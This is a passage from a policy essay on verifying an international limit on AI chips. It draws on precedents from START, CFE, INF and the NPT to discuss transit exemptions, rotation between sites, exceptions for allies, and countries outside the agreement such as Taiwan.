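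Companies and governments will worry about revealing secrets. According to an article in War on the Rocks on limited American and Chinese monitoring, each additional measure of assurance can expose something sensitive. The article describes hardware that could attest to how a chip had been used without revealing the details of the training. Location checks by signal timing reveal even less, but Scher and Thiergart point out that anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location. Until such hardware is secure, inspectors will have to enter the facilities where the chips are kept.

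### Temporary presence

The weapons treaties often exempted equipment that stayed in a country only briefly. Exempting chips in transit is harmless, because a chip in a crate can't compute anything. Scher and colleagues would require 14 days' notice and approval for each transfer, which is stricter than the CFE treaty's exemption for tanks in transit.

START let bombers stay abroad for 30 days without notice. A similar exemption for chips in use would be a serious mistake. If A's million chips in K ran at full speed, they would exceed the draft's limit of 10^24 operations in about 17 minutes, and in 30 days they could perform about 2,500 times that amount. Any exemption for short-term use should therefore limit the number of operations instead of the number of days.

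Rotation could be a problem for chips, as with the bombers at Tindal, because a company could move them between small sites before inspectors arrived. The draft by Scher and colleagues already prohibits this. Clusters too small for the register may stay outside the monitored facilities only if their owners do not rotate them among sites "to defeat monitoring".

A data centre might still need to exceed a ceiling for a while, for example when its operator installs new chips before removing the old ones. Under the draft, even broken chips count as working until officials certify their destruction. The adapted CFE treaty, as published by the OSCE, offers a sensible precedent because it required a state to accept extra inspections when its territorial ceiling was temporarily exceeded.

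### Allies and countries outside the agreement

A would probably ask for an exception for H, as the United States did for Britain in START. If the agreement exempted chips that A's firms sell to H under existing arrangements, the 2 million chips sold in the example would count against nobody. A's account would be 9 million, so its firms could build another million at home and would then be running 12 million chips under a cap of 10 million.

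Allied demand for AI chips is much less predictable than Britain's demand for missiles was, and the Carnegie Endowment urges America's allies to build more data centres to make up for shortages of power and political support in the United States. So a promise that H's computing power would remain "minimum" would give B very little protection. If there has to be an exception, it should set a numerical limit, such as 1 million chips.

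If K refused to join the agreement, a host rule would count none of the 1.5 million chips there. An owner rule would still count 1 million against A and half a million against B, but neither government could guarantee inspectors access to the chips. Under a host rule, A's and B's firms could also build without limit in K, so a host rule needs a ban on placing chips in countries outside the agreement.

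Scher and colleagues propose something close to this. Their draft presumes that parties will refuse to sell AI chips to non-parties, which would give K a reason to join, though non-parties could still rent monitored chips in member countries. That reason would be weaker for a country that could make its own chips, and neither an owner rule nor a host rule would bind such a country unless it signed.

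K might also accept inspectors without becoming a full party, as the countries that hosted INF missiles did. Scher and colleagues suggest this kind of arrangement for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but which most governments do not recognise as a state. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, yet it admits international nuclear inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A similar agreement for chips would let inspectors into Taiwan's factories without requiring China to accept Taiwan as a party.
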